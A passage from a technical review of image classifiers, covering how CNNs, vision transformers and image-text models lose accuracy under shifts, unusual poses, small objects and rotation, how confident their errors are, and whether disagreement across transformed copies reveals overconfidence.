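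## Where invariance is missing, and how confidently models then err

A classifier that ignored every background could still fail to recognize a bus lying on its roof. Its training images show hundreds of upright buses, and the usual loss does not require the network to classify an overturned one as a bus. Whether it does so depends on the invariance built into its design and on what it learns from its data.

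### What convolution and patches provide

A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, so if a cow moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's responses to it also move ten pixels to the right. This property, where the output changes in step with the input, is called equivariance. Invariance would require the output to stay the same. According to *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), convolutional networks are widely believed to be invariant to shifts because people confuse these two properties.

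Averaging the responses over all positions would turn equivariance into invariance if the network kept every position, but most networks discard some between layers. Suppose a filter's responses along a row of pixels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the next layer keeps the first, third and fifth, which are 0, 1, 0. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the next layer keeps only zeros. Real responses spread over several pixels, so the change is usually smaller. ResNet-50 reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels avoid this problem.

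Vision transformers have a similar weakness. If a transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a shift of one pixel changes the content of every patch. Most transformers also add a code for each patch's position, so the same patch gives different features in different places.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) showed that moving an image by a single pixel could drastically change a convolutional network's output. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, ran this kind of test on newer encoders. They cropped a 224 by 224 pixel window from a slightly larger picture and moved the window by one pixel, so that one column left the image and a new one entered, as when a camera turns slightly. They recorded whether the predicted class changed and, to test the features themselves, whether the most similar picture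 among 1,300 others of the same class changed.

| Model | Same class after a random one-pixel shift (%) | Same class after the worst one-pixel shift (%) | Same most similar picture after a random one-pixel shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 |

The class predicted by OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about 2 billion captioned pictures, changed about as often as ResNet-50's, so a large training set alone doesn't guarantee this invariance. Shifman and Weiss report probabilities for only one picture. DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" varied greatly between windows of that picture a few pixels apart. Their other results concern classes and features, not confidence.

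### What networks learn from the data

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated the contribution of the design from that of training by comparing trained and untrained networks. For an image $x$ with features $r(x)$ and a transformation $t$, they measured

$$\text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{d\bigl(r(x),\, r(t(x))\bigr)}{b},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the features before and after the transformation and $b$ is the distance between the features of two randomly chosen images. A value of 1 means that the features don't change at all.

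An untrained ResNet-18 was equivariant to shifts but not invariant. Training on ImageNet made both the ResNet and a vision transformer more invariant to shifts and to changes in color and brightness, and the transformer became slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet. Average invariance to zooming in stayed the same, and invariance to rotation and shear fell. A likely reason is that the direction of an edge helps to tell objects apart when almost all of them are upright, so training favors features that respond to it.

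Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the architecture or the augmentation. Networks became more invariant to changes that occur within ImageNet's classes and less invariant to those that don't. Standard augmentation with random crops and mirror images made them only slightly more invariant to shifts and had little effect on invariance to scale, but it did raise accuracy. Randomly shifting the training images raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.5% to 69.1%, although convolution supposedly makes such shifts unnecessary.

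For someone who uses a pretrained encoder on a new task, what matters is whether the learned invariances carry over. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, tested this with small synthetic pictures, each showing one of 61 cut-out objects on a nature photograph. They trained networks on 18 transformations, such as rotation, blur and color inversion, one per network. They then measured how far a transformation moved the features, relative to the average distance between two random images. Lower values mean more invariance:

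| Test images | Network trained on this transformation | Network trained on another one | Network trained without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The invariance carried over almost completely to new objects but only partly to real photographs and random patterns. Learning to ignore one transformation, such as blur, hardly helped a network ignore others, such as rotation.

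In a second experiment, Speicher and colleagues froze the encoders and trained new linear heads to recognize new objects. Encoders that had learned the transformations present in the new task did much better than those that had learned different ones. On the synthetic pictures, this match mattered more than the architecture or the number of training images, which ranged from 1,000 to 500,000. On CIFAR photographs, the number of training images mattered at least as much. The right invariances also mattered less when they fine-tuned the whole network on plenty of new data. The researchers measured features and accuracy but did not measure confidence.

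Fine-tuning can also remove an invariance that pretraining provided. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) found that pretrained models were not robust to changes in pose, size and similar factors if their fine-tuning data varied little. Fine-tuning generally made models less robust than leaving the encoder frozen. More pretraining data helped, and architecture mattered little.

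### Objects in unusual poses

The best-known experiment on pose, and one of the few that recorded confidence, is *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018). It rendered 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet's classes, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against the same plain background color and showed them to Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. In views typical of ImageNet, the network was right 83.2% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.78, so it was slightly underconfident.

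Alcorn and colleagues then placed each object at random angles, positions and distances. The network classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of these poses. It gave the 30 objects 797 different wrong labels with confidence above 0.7, with a median of 240 per object. These confident errors occurred throughout the range of poses, whereas correct answers were concentrated at certain angles and at short distances. Turning an object about 10 degrees from a pose that the network recognized could cause an error.

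Most errors, however, had low confidence. The typical median confidence was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But a model can be badly overconfident even if its errors have low confidence. For example, if a model has 3% accuracy on an object and a median confidence of 0.21 on its errors, at least half of those errors have a confidence of 0.21 or more. Its mean confidence over all poses is then at least 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.10, which is more than three times its accuracy. Some of the error may be unavoidable, because the random poses include distant objects and views that hide their most recognizable parts.

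Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 more recent networks on rendered images of 17 objects that a ResNet-50 recognized more than 90% of the time when upright. Turning these objects by between 11 and 349 degrees lowered accuracy by 29.5 points on average, with a range of 14.5 to 45.5 points across networks. Architecture and training objective made little difference, but networks trained on very large datasets did much better. The best network, an EfficientNet trained with the Noisy Student method on 300 million images, still mistook a tank at 90 degrees for a shield.

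Accuracy fell further when several things changed at once. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects around all three axes and also resized them, accuracy was close to the product of the accuracies for rotation alone and resizing alone. A network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 70% of the time on resized ones would be right about 56% of the time on objects that are both rotated and resized.

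The renderings probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on frames from videos that people recorded while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy on these frames was on average only 5.2 points lower than on newly collected ImageNet-style photographs of the same classes. Such videos rarely show an object like a chair from below. The study reports confidence only for examples of individual errors.

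Newer self-supervised encoders still have trouble with unusual views. Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, rendered objects from five directions, with 160 images for each. The DINO models classified each image by its most similar training images, while ResNet-50 used its ordinary head:

| Model | Front (%) | Back (%) | From above (%) |
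|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 43.8 | 28.1 | 18.1 |
| DINOv3-L | 44.4 | 31.3 | 21.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.6 | 11.3 | 1.9 |

Leinberger reports accuracy by viewpoint, but not calibration. Accuracy is low even for front views, because the images also vary in material, lighting and background. Leinberger argues that fine-tuning often destroys invariance, but the accuracy results are mixed. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered a smaller DINOv2 model's accuracy on these renderings from 31.7% to 29.1%, but raised a CLIP model's from 8.6% to 25.7%.

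Invariance to pose may be harder to learn than invariance to the transformations Speicher and colleagues used. In their experiment, invariance carried over to new objects, but when Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their objects to the training set, the network didn't do much better on new objects of the same classes. Rotating a flat picture moves the pixels in the same way whatever the picture shows, whereas rotating a bus in space reveals its underside, which is little help in predicting what another vehicle's underside looks like.

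### Small and off-center objects

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and make it large. In ImageNet, the labeled object covers about half of the picture on average. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested what happens without this regularity. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the gaps with plausible background, and pasted the objects back at three sizes, either in the center or in a corner. The background came either from the same picture or from a random one. A ResNet-50 that was right on 76.1% of the original pictures had these accuracies:

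| Object's share of the picture | Center, own background (%) | Center, random background (%) | Corner, own background (%) | Corner, random background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9 | 46.6 | 64.2 | 46.6 |
| 9/64 | 56.5 | 28.4 | 52.5 | 27.4 |
| 1/16 | 38.6 | 8.7 | 32.5 | 7.0 |

Size mattered far more than position, and the background mattered more when the object was small. For centered objects, a random background eliminated 29% of the correct answers when the object covered a quarter of the picture and 77% when it covered a sixteenth. This fits the log-odds calculation for shortcuts, in which the background determines the answer when the evidence from the object is weak. A small object provides weaker evidence partly because it has fewer pixels, and no classifier could fully compensate for that.

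A ResNet-50 trained with stronger augmentation did better on most of these images but worse on small objects in a corner with a random background, where its accuracy was 4.5%. A vision transformer pretrained with CLIP's method and then fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 5.6% on the same images. The pasted rectangles included a little of each object's original surroundings, so the random backgrounds didn't remove every contextual cue. Fatima and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results show that small objects make a shortcut more harmful, but not whether the resulting errors are confident.

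### Rotated pictures and image-text models

Recent work on rotation has mostly tested models that answer questions about pictures. *RotBench* (2025) asked such models whether a picture was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified all the upright pictures but only 30% of those turned by 90 degrees. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), three open models had to estimate how far an object had turned. Between 91.8% and 99.6% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. People were right only 56.5% of the time, but their errors were usually close to the true angle.

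Neither result shows that these models fail to recognize rotated objects. An encoder whose features were perfectly invariant to rotation would do very badly on both tests, because they would contain no information about the angle. A test for missing invariance has to compare how a model identifies the pictured object at different angles.

Mithila (2026), in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, tested Gemma-3, an image-text model from Google, on rotated pictures. She used the same prompt for each rotated version of a picture and made the model's output deterministic, so that chance could not explain a difference. Gemma-3 described a rotated portrait of an elderly man as an animal, and its description of a herder with horses changed to a different scene when the picture was rotated. These case studies cover only a few pictures,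 so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Mithila did not measure how confident Gemma-3 was in its descriptions.

### How far the features move, and in which direction

The logits explain why some of these errors are confident and others are not. Let $\Delta = r(t(x)) - r(x)$ be the change in the features that a transformation causes. With a linear head, the lead of the true class $y$ over another class $m$ becomes

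$$(z_y - z_m)_{\text{after}} = (z_y - z_m)_{\text{before}} + (w_y - w_m)\cdot\Delta.$$

As in the earlier formula for confidence, only the part of the change along one direction, here $w_y - w_m$, matters. This may be why, in the tests by Shifman and Weiss, the most similar picture changed more often than the class. *PoseBench* (2026) finds that the features of current encoders broadly retain information about an object's rotation, but a classifier built on them wouldn't necessarily mislabel the rotated object, because its head may give that information little weight.

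Suppose a two-class model gives "cow" a lead of 5 over "camel", which corresponds to a confidence of 0.993. If a transformation reduces this lead by less than 5, the model still answers "cow", but with lower confidence. If the reduction is between 5 and 7.2, the model wrongly answers "camel" with a confidence below 0.9, because the image ends up near the boundary between the classes. Any larger reduction puts the image deep in the "camel" region, and the model makes the same error with a confidence above 0.9.

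A tiny change can push an image that starts near the decision boundary across it, but the image will still be near the boundary afterwards. One-pixel shifts that move the features only slightly should therefore mostly cause low-confidence errors, while a large change of pose can cause confident ones.

When an image is transformed gradually, the model's confidence usually falls before the prediction switches to the wrong class, then rises again. Suppose the logit lead of "cow" falls linearly from 5 when the picture is upright to −5 when it is on its side. The prediction changes at 45 degrees, and confidence is below 0.9 only between about 25 and 65 degrees. Above 65 degrees, the model is wrong with confidence above 0.9. Doubling all logits would narrow the low-confidence range to between about 35 and 55 degrees, so low confidence gives less warning of an error when logits are inflated.

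*Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020) describes how LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits, classified a 1 at different rotations. It classified the upright digit correctly with 99% confidence. A slight rotation reduced its confidence to 74%, and at 90 degrees it classified the digit as a 7 with 99% confidence, probably because the rotated 1 resembled the horizontal stroke of a 7. When a transformed image looks like another class's training images, even an encoder that represents shapes well can place it deep in that class's region.

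The features of a transformed image can also end up far from those of all training images. As shown earlier, a linear head can still be very confident if these features are large. If several classes have similar logits, confidence will be low instead. With 1,000 classes it can fall far below 0.5, which could explain why the errors on randomly posed objects had a typical confidence of only 0.21.

Few studies have measured how closely confidence follows such changes in the features of pretrained encoders. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did so for satellite image classifiers under clouds, motion blur and noise. The correlation between feature change and confidence was only about −0.17 for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. It was about −0.07 for encoders pretrained on satellite images, so their confidence hardly fell as their features changed. About 14% of the satellite-pretrained encoders'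 predictions were confident but wrong despite a large change in features, roughly 2.4 times the share for the photograph-pretrained encoders. These corruptions obscure image content rather than turn or move objects, so the results may not apply to changes in pose.

### Are shortcuts and missing invariance one cause or two?

A cow is still a cow when the grass behind it is replaced with sand. A classifier that changes its answer lacks invariance to the background, so in this broad sense every shortcut is a missing invariance.

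The reverse isn't true. In most datasets, upright pose is as consistent as any background, but cows and camels are both upright, so pose doesn't help tell them apart and isn't a spurious feature by the definition used so far. It becomes one if the classes differ in their usual pose. For example, if the training images show bats hanging upside down and birds sitting upright, a classifier may label an upside-down bird "bat" because of its pose.

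In the example with 95% of the camels on sand, the sand lowers the log-odds of "cow" by 2.94, so one can predict both the wrong label and how confident the model will be. But the training images don't determine a similar term for an upside-down cow, so its label depends on how weights fitted to upright animals happen to respond.

Alcorn and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of error occur. A single association between upside-down objects and one class cannot explain a median of 240 different confident wrong labels per object. But the wrong labels were not random, since typically 47% of an object's most frequent labels were the same under all three levels of lighting compared. Certain views therefore lead to certain labels, perhaps because those views resemble the usual view of another class.

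A classifier can also rely on a spurious feature without lacking invariance, or lack invariance without relying on a spurious feature. If an X-ray has a hospital's mark in the corner, rotating the picture rotates the mark but doesn't remove it. A classifier that relies on the mark and recognizes it at every angle can be perfectly invariant to rotation and still call a healthy patient sick, with the same confidence each time. Comparing its answers across rotated copies would not reveal the shortcut. Conversely, Alcorn and colleagues rendered objects against a plain background. The network did well on typical views and failed on most others against that same background, so a background shortcut can't explain the difference.

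A tight crop removes the sand behind a cow and also enlarges the cow, and *Corner Cases* shows that both changes can affect the classifier's prediction. Enlarging the cow while keeping the sand visible would isolate the effect of the cow's size.

Pose and background can also interact. Abbas and Deny compared turning only the object with turning the whole picture. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, and their accuracy fell when only the background turned, which suggests they used the background as evidence and recognized it best when upright. The best networks did better when object and background turned together, and they improved when a plain color replaced the scenery. Abbas and Deny infer that the mismatch between a rotated object and an upright scene lowered their accuracy. Noisy Student, one of the best networks, was trained on rotated pictures,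 which offers another explanation, but SWAG, another of them, was not. An ordinary rotation test, which turns the whole picture, can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a network recognizes the rotated object itself.

To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to vary pose and background independently, with the same object at the same size and place, and record the logits. Suppose a clear upright cow contributes 4 to the log-odds of "cow" and a rotated one only 1, while grass adds 2.94 and sand subtracts 2.94:

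| Cow | Background | Log-odds of "cow" | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Grass | 6.94 | cow | 0.999 |
| Upright | Sand | 1.06 | cow | 0.74 |
| Rotated | Grass | 3.94 | cow | 0.98 |
| Rotated | Sand | −1.94 | camel | 0.87 |

Only the rotated cow on sand is misclassified, but rotation and background each affect the log-odds separately, and their effects add up. From accuracy alone, one might conclude that neither matters by itself, or that the network has a special problem with the combination. If the background affected the log-odds more for rotated cows than for upright ones, the two causes would interact in the network itself.

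Such an experiment would need a plain background as a control, to show how much of the pose effect remains without scenery. Fitting a temperature on ordinary pictures beforehand would reduce the contribution of logits that are too large everywhere. People should also label the rotated objects, to identify pictures that don't contain enough evidence to recognize the object. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used a similar control by giving people and networks the same choice between two labels for each picture.

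Each existing study covers only part of this design. Alcorn and colleagues recorded confidence but used a plain background in their main tests. Abbas and Deny varied pose and background, but their natural scenes always suited the object, so none suggested a wrong class. Fatima and colleagues used unsuitable backgrounds but varied size and position instead of pose. Neither Abbas and Deny nor Fatima and colleagues report how overconfident the networks were.

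Changing the test images shows what a trained network relies on, but finding out why it learned to rely on it requires changing the training data. One could train four networks on rendered animals, with backgrounds either correlated with the label or random, and poses either varied or always upright. Speicher and colleagues ran an experiment similar to part of this design, in which they pasted small objects at random onto photographs and trained networks to classify the photographs. Swapping the pasted object moved these networks' features by 0.08 on the study's scale, compared with 0.21 for networks that had never seen such objects in training. When the label was the pasted object instead, the value was 0.99.

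Networks can learn to ignore a feature that varies independently of the label. A background that is correlated with the label does not vary independently of it, and the pose of objects usually shown upright hardly varies. Adding one kind of variation doesn't necessarily fix the other problem and can make it worse. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, random crops strengthened the association between webs and spiders.

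## Does disagreement between transformed copies reveal overconfidence?

Transformed copies of a picture share one correct label, so if a classifier labels them differently, at least one of its answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct label. Suppose a classifier sees a picture of a dog in four rotations and answers "dog" three times and "cat" once, always with a confidence of 0.9. At most three of the four answers are right, so its accuracy on these pictures is at most 0.75 and it is overconfident by at least 0.15.

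This bound covers the rotated copies, but people usually care about the upright photograph, which the model may have classified correctly. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since the model could have wrongly answered "cat" all four times. Only experiments can show whether disagreement tends to go with overconfidence on ordinary pictures. Researchers have looked for this link by comparing whole models and by comparing single images.

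### Comparing models

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a score called effective invariance. Let $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{p}$ be the predicted class and the confidence for an image, and $\hat{y}_t$ and $\hat{p}_t$ the same for its transformed copy. The score is the geometric mean of the two confidences if the classes agree, and zero otherwise:

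$$\text{EI} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{\hat{p}\,\hat{p}_t} & \text{if } \hat{y} = \hat{y}_t, \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{y} \neq \hat{y}_t. \end{cases}$$

If a model predicts "dog" with confidence 0.9 for the original image and 0.4 for the transformed copy, the score is 0.6. A model's score on a test set is the average over all images.

Deng and colleagues computed this score for 150 ImageNet classifiers. 100 were trained only on ImageNet, 35 were pretrained on much larger datasets, and 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabeled images. The researchers either rotated the copies by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or converted them to grayscale. The eight test sets were the ordinary ImageNet validation images, three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A (hard photographs), ImageNet-R (renditions), a set of sketches, and a set of blurred images.

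More accurate models generally had higher scores on every test set. For rotation, the correlation between score and accuracy was above 0.9 on most sets and at least 0.88 on the two hardest, ImageNet-A and the blurred pictures. For grayscale, it was above 0.82 on every set. Models trained on more data tended to have higher accuracy and higher scores. Among 14 ResNet-50s trained with strong augmentation, score and accuracy rose together on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet-A.

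Deng and colleagues designed effective invariance as an alternative to measures like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two whole probability vectors. The divergence is zero if the vectors are identical and grows as they differ. In an example from the paper, a model gives both copies the same class, with high confidence in one case and low confidence in another. The divergence is 0.076 in the high-confidence case and 0.019 in the low-confidence case, so by this measure the model is more invariant when it is unconfident. Effective invariance reverses the order, with scores of 0.630 and 0.112.

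The divergence also tracked accuracy less closely than effective invariance did. A smaller divergence means more invariance, so a negative correlation with accuracy is expected. The correlation was −0.861 on the ordinary ImageNet images, but −0.173, −0.297 and +0.131 on three shifted sets, where the correlations for effective invariance stayed above 0.9.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the divergence is the worse measure of invariance, but this depends on the definition of invariance. If it means that the output stays the same, as defined at the start, a model that predicts "dog" with probability 0.2 for both copies, with all other probabilities unchanged, is perfectly invariant. Its divergence is correctly zero, but its effective invariance is only 0.2. Effective invariance measures a mixture of stability and confidence, which predicts accuracy better than output stability alone.

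However, confidence can't explain the whole correlation. Deng and colleagues also tested average confidence without transformed copies, and it tracked accuracy less closely on the shifted sets. The share of images that kept their class when transformed did better than some alternatives but not as well as the combined score.

### Why these correlations do not measure calibration

Effective invariance is calculated partly from confidence, so it can rise when a model becomes more overconfident. As shown earlier, tripling the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.95. A model that produces the original logits for both copies of every image and is right 67% of the time is calibrated. Tripling its logits makes it overconfident by 0.28, but also improves its effective invariance from 0.67 to 0.95.

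Correlation with accuracy also does not measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. Three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could have scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, which correlate perfectly with the accuracies. If the predicted class and the confidence never change between copies, these scores are the models' mean confidences, so all three models are overconfident by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 respectively.

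The study does suggest an indirect way to estimate overconfidence without labels. Deng and colleagues compared a single model's accuracy and effective invariance on many corrupted versions of ImageNet and found correlations above 0.93 for each of three models, including a ResNet-152 and a ViT. A line fitted to such data could be used to estimate the model's accuracy on new, unlabeled images from its effective invariance. Subtracting that accuracy from the model's mean confidence would then give an estimate of its overconfidence. They propose only the accuracy estimate and did not test the subtraction. The fitted line might also fail when backgrounds change, since corruptions like blur and noise don't move objects to new settings.

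There appears to be no published study that correlates invariance with ECE across a large number of models. Even if someone found such a correlation, it would be hard to interpret, because accuracy is related to both. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the study by Minderer and colleagues mentioned earlier, found a strong positive correlation between ECE and error rate within every family of models, across model variants and datasets. For some families, a simple power law described it well:

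$$\text{ECE} = a \cdot (\text{error rate})^k.$$

The constants $a$ and $k$ differed between families, so two models with the same accuracy can still differ in calibration.

More accurate models also have higher effective invariance, so they could show low ECE and high invariance together even if neither affected the other. On familiar images, high invariance could instead accompany high ECE, because ConvNeXt and other newer models in *Beyond Overconfidence* were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. A convincing study would first fit a temperature to each model on ordinary images, then compare models of similar accuracy, measuring agreement between predicted classes rather than a score that includes confidence.

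### Sorting images by how they react

Within a single model, predictions that change under a transformation may be less well calibrated than those that don't, and an average can hide this difference, as it can with aligned and misaligned images. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on every image and is right on 95% of the images that keep their predicted class but only 70% of those that change it. If 80% of the images keep their predicted class, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which matches the confidence, although the model is overconfident by 0.20 on the other 20% of images.

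*Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations* (2021) proposes a calibration method that requires the average confidence in a bin to equal a weighted sum of two accuracies, one for images whose predicted class changes under transformation and one for the rest. The same equation holds for any division of the images, even by the day of the week they were taken. Dividing them by whether the prediction changes helps only if the two groups differ in accuracy.

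In *Improving Classifier Confidence using Lossy Label-Invariant Transformations*, Jang, Lee and Weimer (2020) provide the most direct evidence that calibration differs between such groups. They shrank or darkened ImageNet pictures by random amounts and recorded how a ResNet-152's predictions changed. They chose these transformations because a well-calibrated model should predict the same class with less confidence when an object is harder to see. They then sorted the original images into four groups, based on whether the predicted class changed and whether confidence rose, and ranked the groups by ECE.

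Jang and colleagues shrank and darkened images by various amounts. For about 80% of these amounts, ECE was lowest for images that kept their class without gaining confidence. Images that changed class and gained confidence usually had the highest ECE under shrinking, and had it about half of the time under darkening. Under shrinking, images that changed class and lost confidence usually had a lower ECE than those that kept their class and gained confidence, but darkening reversed this order. A change of class was therefore not always a sign of worse calibration.

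Jang and colleagues calibrated the model with a separate temperature for each of these groups. They repeated this with other randomly chosen transformations, so an image can belong to a different group each time. For both a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-161, they report lower calibration errors on ImageNet than with a single temperature or with any of several other corrections.

The ranking doesn't show which groups are overconfident, because ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Small groups also tend to have a higher ECE by chance, since the accuracy in each bin is noisier. If few pictures both changed class and gained confidence, that group's high ECE may come partly from its small size.

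### Using disagreement to detect errors

Two years earlier, *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) had used the same idea to detect failures. The paper shows two photographs that a classifier labeled with nearly complete confidence, one correctly and one wrongly. Slight transformations made the probabilities fluctuate for the misclassified photograph but hardly changed them for the other. In such a case, disagreement between the copies reveals an error that a single confidence score does not.

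Bahat and Shakhnarovich made five copies of each image: one mirrored, one slightly blurred, one in grayscale, one with 30% more contrast, and one with adjusted brightness. They left the classifier unchanged and fed its highest logits for the original and the copies into a small neural network, the detector, which learned to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They trained the detector on images the classifier hadn't trained on, because classifiers make too few mistakes on their own training images.

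To find out how much the copies contributed, one has to compare this detector with another that sees only the logits of the original image. The values in the table are AUROCs for failure detection:

| Method | STL-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.806 | 0.834 |
| Detector with the original image's logits | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| Detector with logits of all copies | 0.846 | 0.864 |

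On STL-10, most of the improvement came from the transformed copies. On CIFAR-100, the copies and the trained detector contributed about equally. For an Inception-ResNet classifier on ImageNet, the copies raised the AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.875.

Disagreement was more useful combined with confidence than on its own. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also ranked the STL-10 predictions only by how much the probabilities differed between the original image and one transformed copy. Mirroring gave an AUROC of 0.809, almost the same as ranking by confidence, while grayscale gave only 0.708.

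In a revised version, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, replaced the trained detector with a simple average. If $\hat{y}$ is the class predicted for the original, the new score is the average probability of that class over the original and its transformed copies $x_0, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{i=0}^{n} p_{\hat{y}}(x_i).$$

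Bahat and Shakhnarovich made the copies by mirroring, shifting, or zooming in on each picture, or by changing its contrast or brightness. They avoided turning pictures upside down because few people take upside-down pictures, and recommended adapting the transformations to the task, since a mirrored digit may not be a digit. They report that the score ranked errors better than earlier methods on five datasets, including ImageNet.

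They present the score as a way to decide which predictions to reject, not as a calibrated probability. Averaging the predictions also affects calibration, because it lowers confidence when the copies disagree. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "cow" 0.9 for one copy and "camel" 0.8 for the other. Its mean confidence is 0.85, but the average probability of "cow" is only (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the mean confidence over the copies, whether or not their disagreement is related to errors. Averaging therefore tends to reduce the ECE of an overconfident model simply by lowering its confidence, and can make calibration worse for an underconfident model like ConvNeXt. To show that disagreement itself is informative about calibration, a study would have to show that averaging works better than a correction that lowers confidence by the same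 amount without using any copies.

### Averaging and then recalibrating

Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, came closer to such a comparison by measuring what test-time augmentation adds to a model that already has a temperature or another correction. Test-time augmentation combines a model's predictions on several altered versions of an image. They made four copies of each test image with random combinations of mirroring, rotations of up to 10 degrees, slight zooms, brightness changes and mild perspective distortions. They then averaged the logits of the original and its copies and applied the correction to the average. They fitted the correction on ordinary validation images, without copies.

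Averaging logits affects confidence differently from averaging probabilities. Suppose the logit for "cow" is 6 higher than the logit for "camel" in one copy and equal to it in the other. The probabilities of "cow" are 0.998 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Averaging the logits instead gives a difference of 3 and a probability of 0.95.

The study used nine convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or images of skin lesions, where the task was to tell melanoma from benign moles. The table gives averages over the nine networks with temperature scaling, all as percentages:

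| Test images | Accuracy, without / with copies | ECE, without / with copies | Brier score, without / with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9 / 97.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 4.7 / 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3 / 85.2 | 2.6 / 2.3 | 22.6 / 21.5 |
| Skin lesions | 85.1 / 86.9 | 2.7 / 3.3 | 21.2 / 19.3 |

On the skin images, ECE rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points with all four corrections tested, although these differences are smaller than the variation between networks. The Brier score improved everywhere, but it also improves when a model tells classes apart better, and accuracy rose on all three datasets. ECE probably rose because the corrections were designed for the logits of single images. Averaging changes both the size of the logits and the accuracy, so the old temperature may no longer fit.

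The copies helped more on shifted images. Hekler and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR test images in 19 ways at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-100, adding copies lowered the ECE for every type of corruption and every correction shown. Adding copies also lowered the Brier score on skin images from hospitals in New York and Sydney, which the networks had not seen in training.

For one network, a ResNet-34, the paper reports how often high-confidence predictions on the 830 New York images were right. Multiplying the share that were wrong by the number of predictions gives the number of confident errors:

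| Method | Predictions with confidence above 0.95 | Accuracy (%) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 666 | 74.3 | 171 |
| Temperature scaling | 130 | 83.8 | 21 |
| Temperature scaling with copies | 119 | 85.7 | 17 |

Temperature scaling alone eliminated 150 of the 171 confident errors, mostly by making fewer predictions confident, and the copies eliminated four more. That left 17 errors, but fewer than six of the remaining 119 confident predictions should have been wrong if they had been calibrated. Disagreement between copies therefore explains little of this network's overconfidence in New York, at least for the mild transformations that Hekler and colleagues used.

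At a threshold of 0.8, the copies made more of a difference. Each version accepted 540 predictions, but errors among them fell from 134 to 115 with the copies. Some of this gain may come from better predictions rather than better confidence, because averaging the logits can also change the predicted class.

### Agreement as a probability

Some commercial services return a label without a probability. Users can still send them several versions of a picture and count how often the answer stays the same. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, developed a method to turn this count into a probability.

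Their derivation starts with two classes. Suppose an image has a logit lead of $m$ for class A, and random transformations change this lead by amounts that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $a$. The model still answers A as long as the change doesn't cancel the lead. The share of copies labeled A is then $p_A = \Phi(m/a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for $m$ and applying the softmax gives

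$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}}.$$

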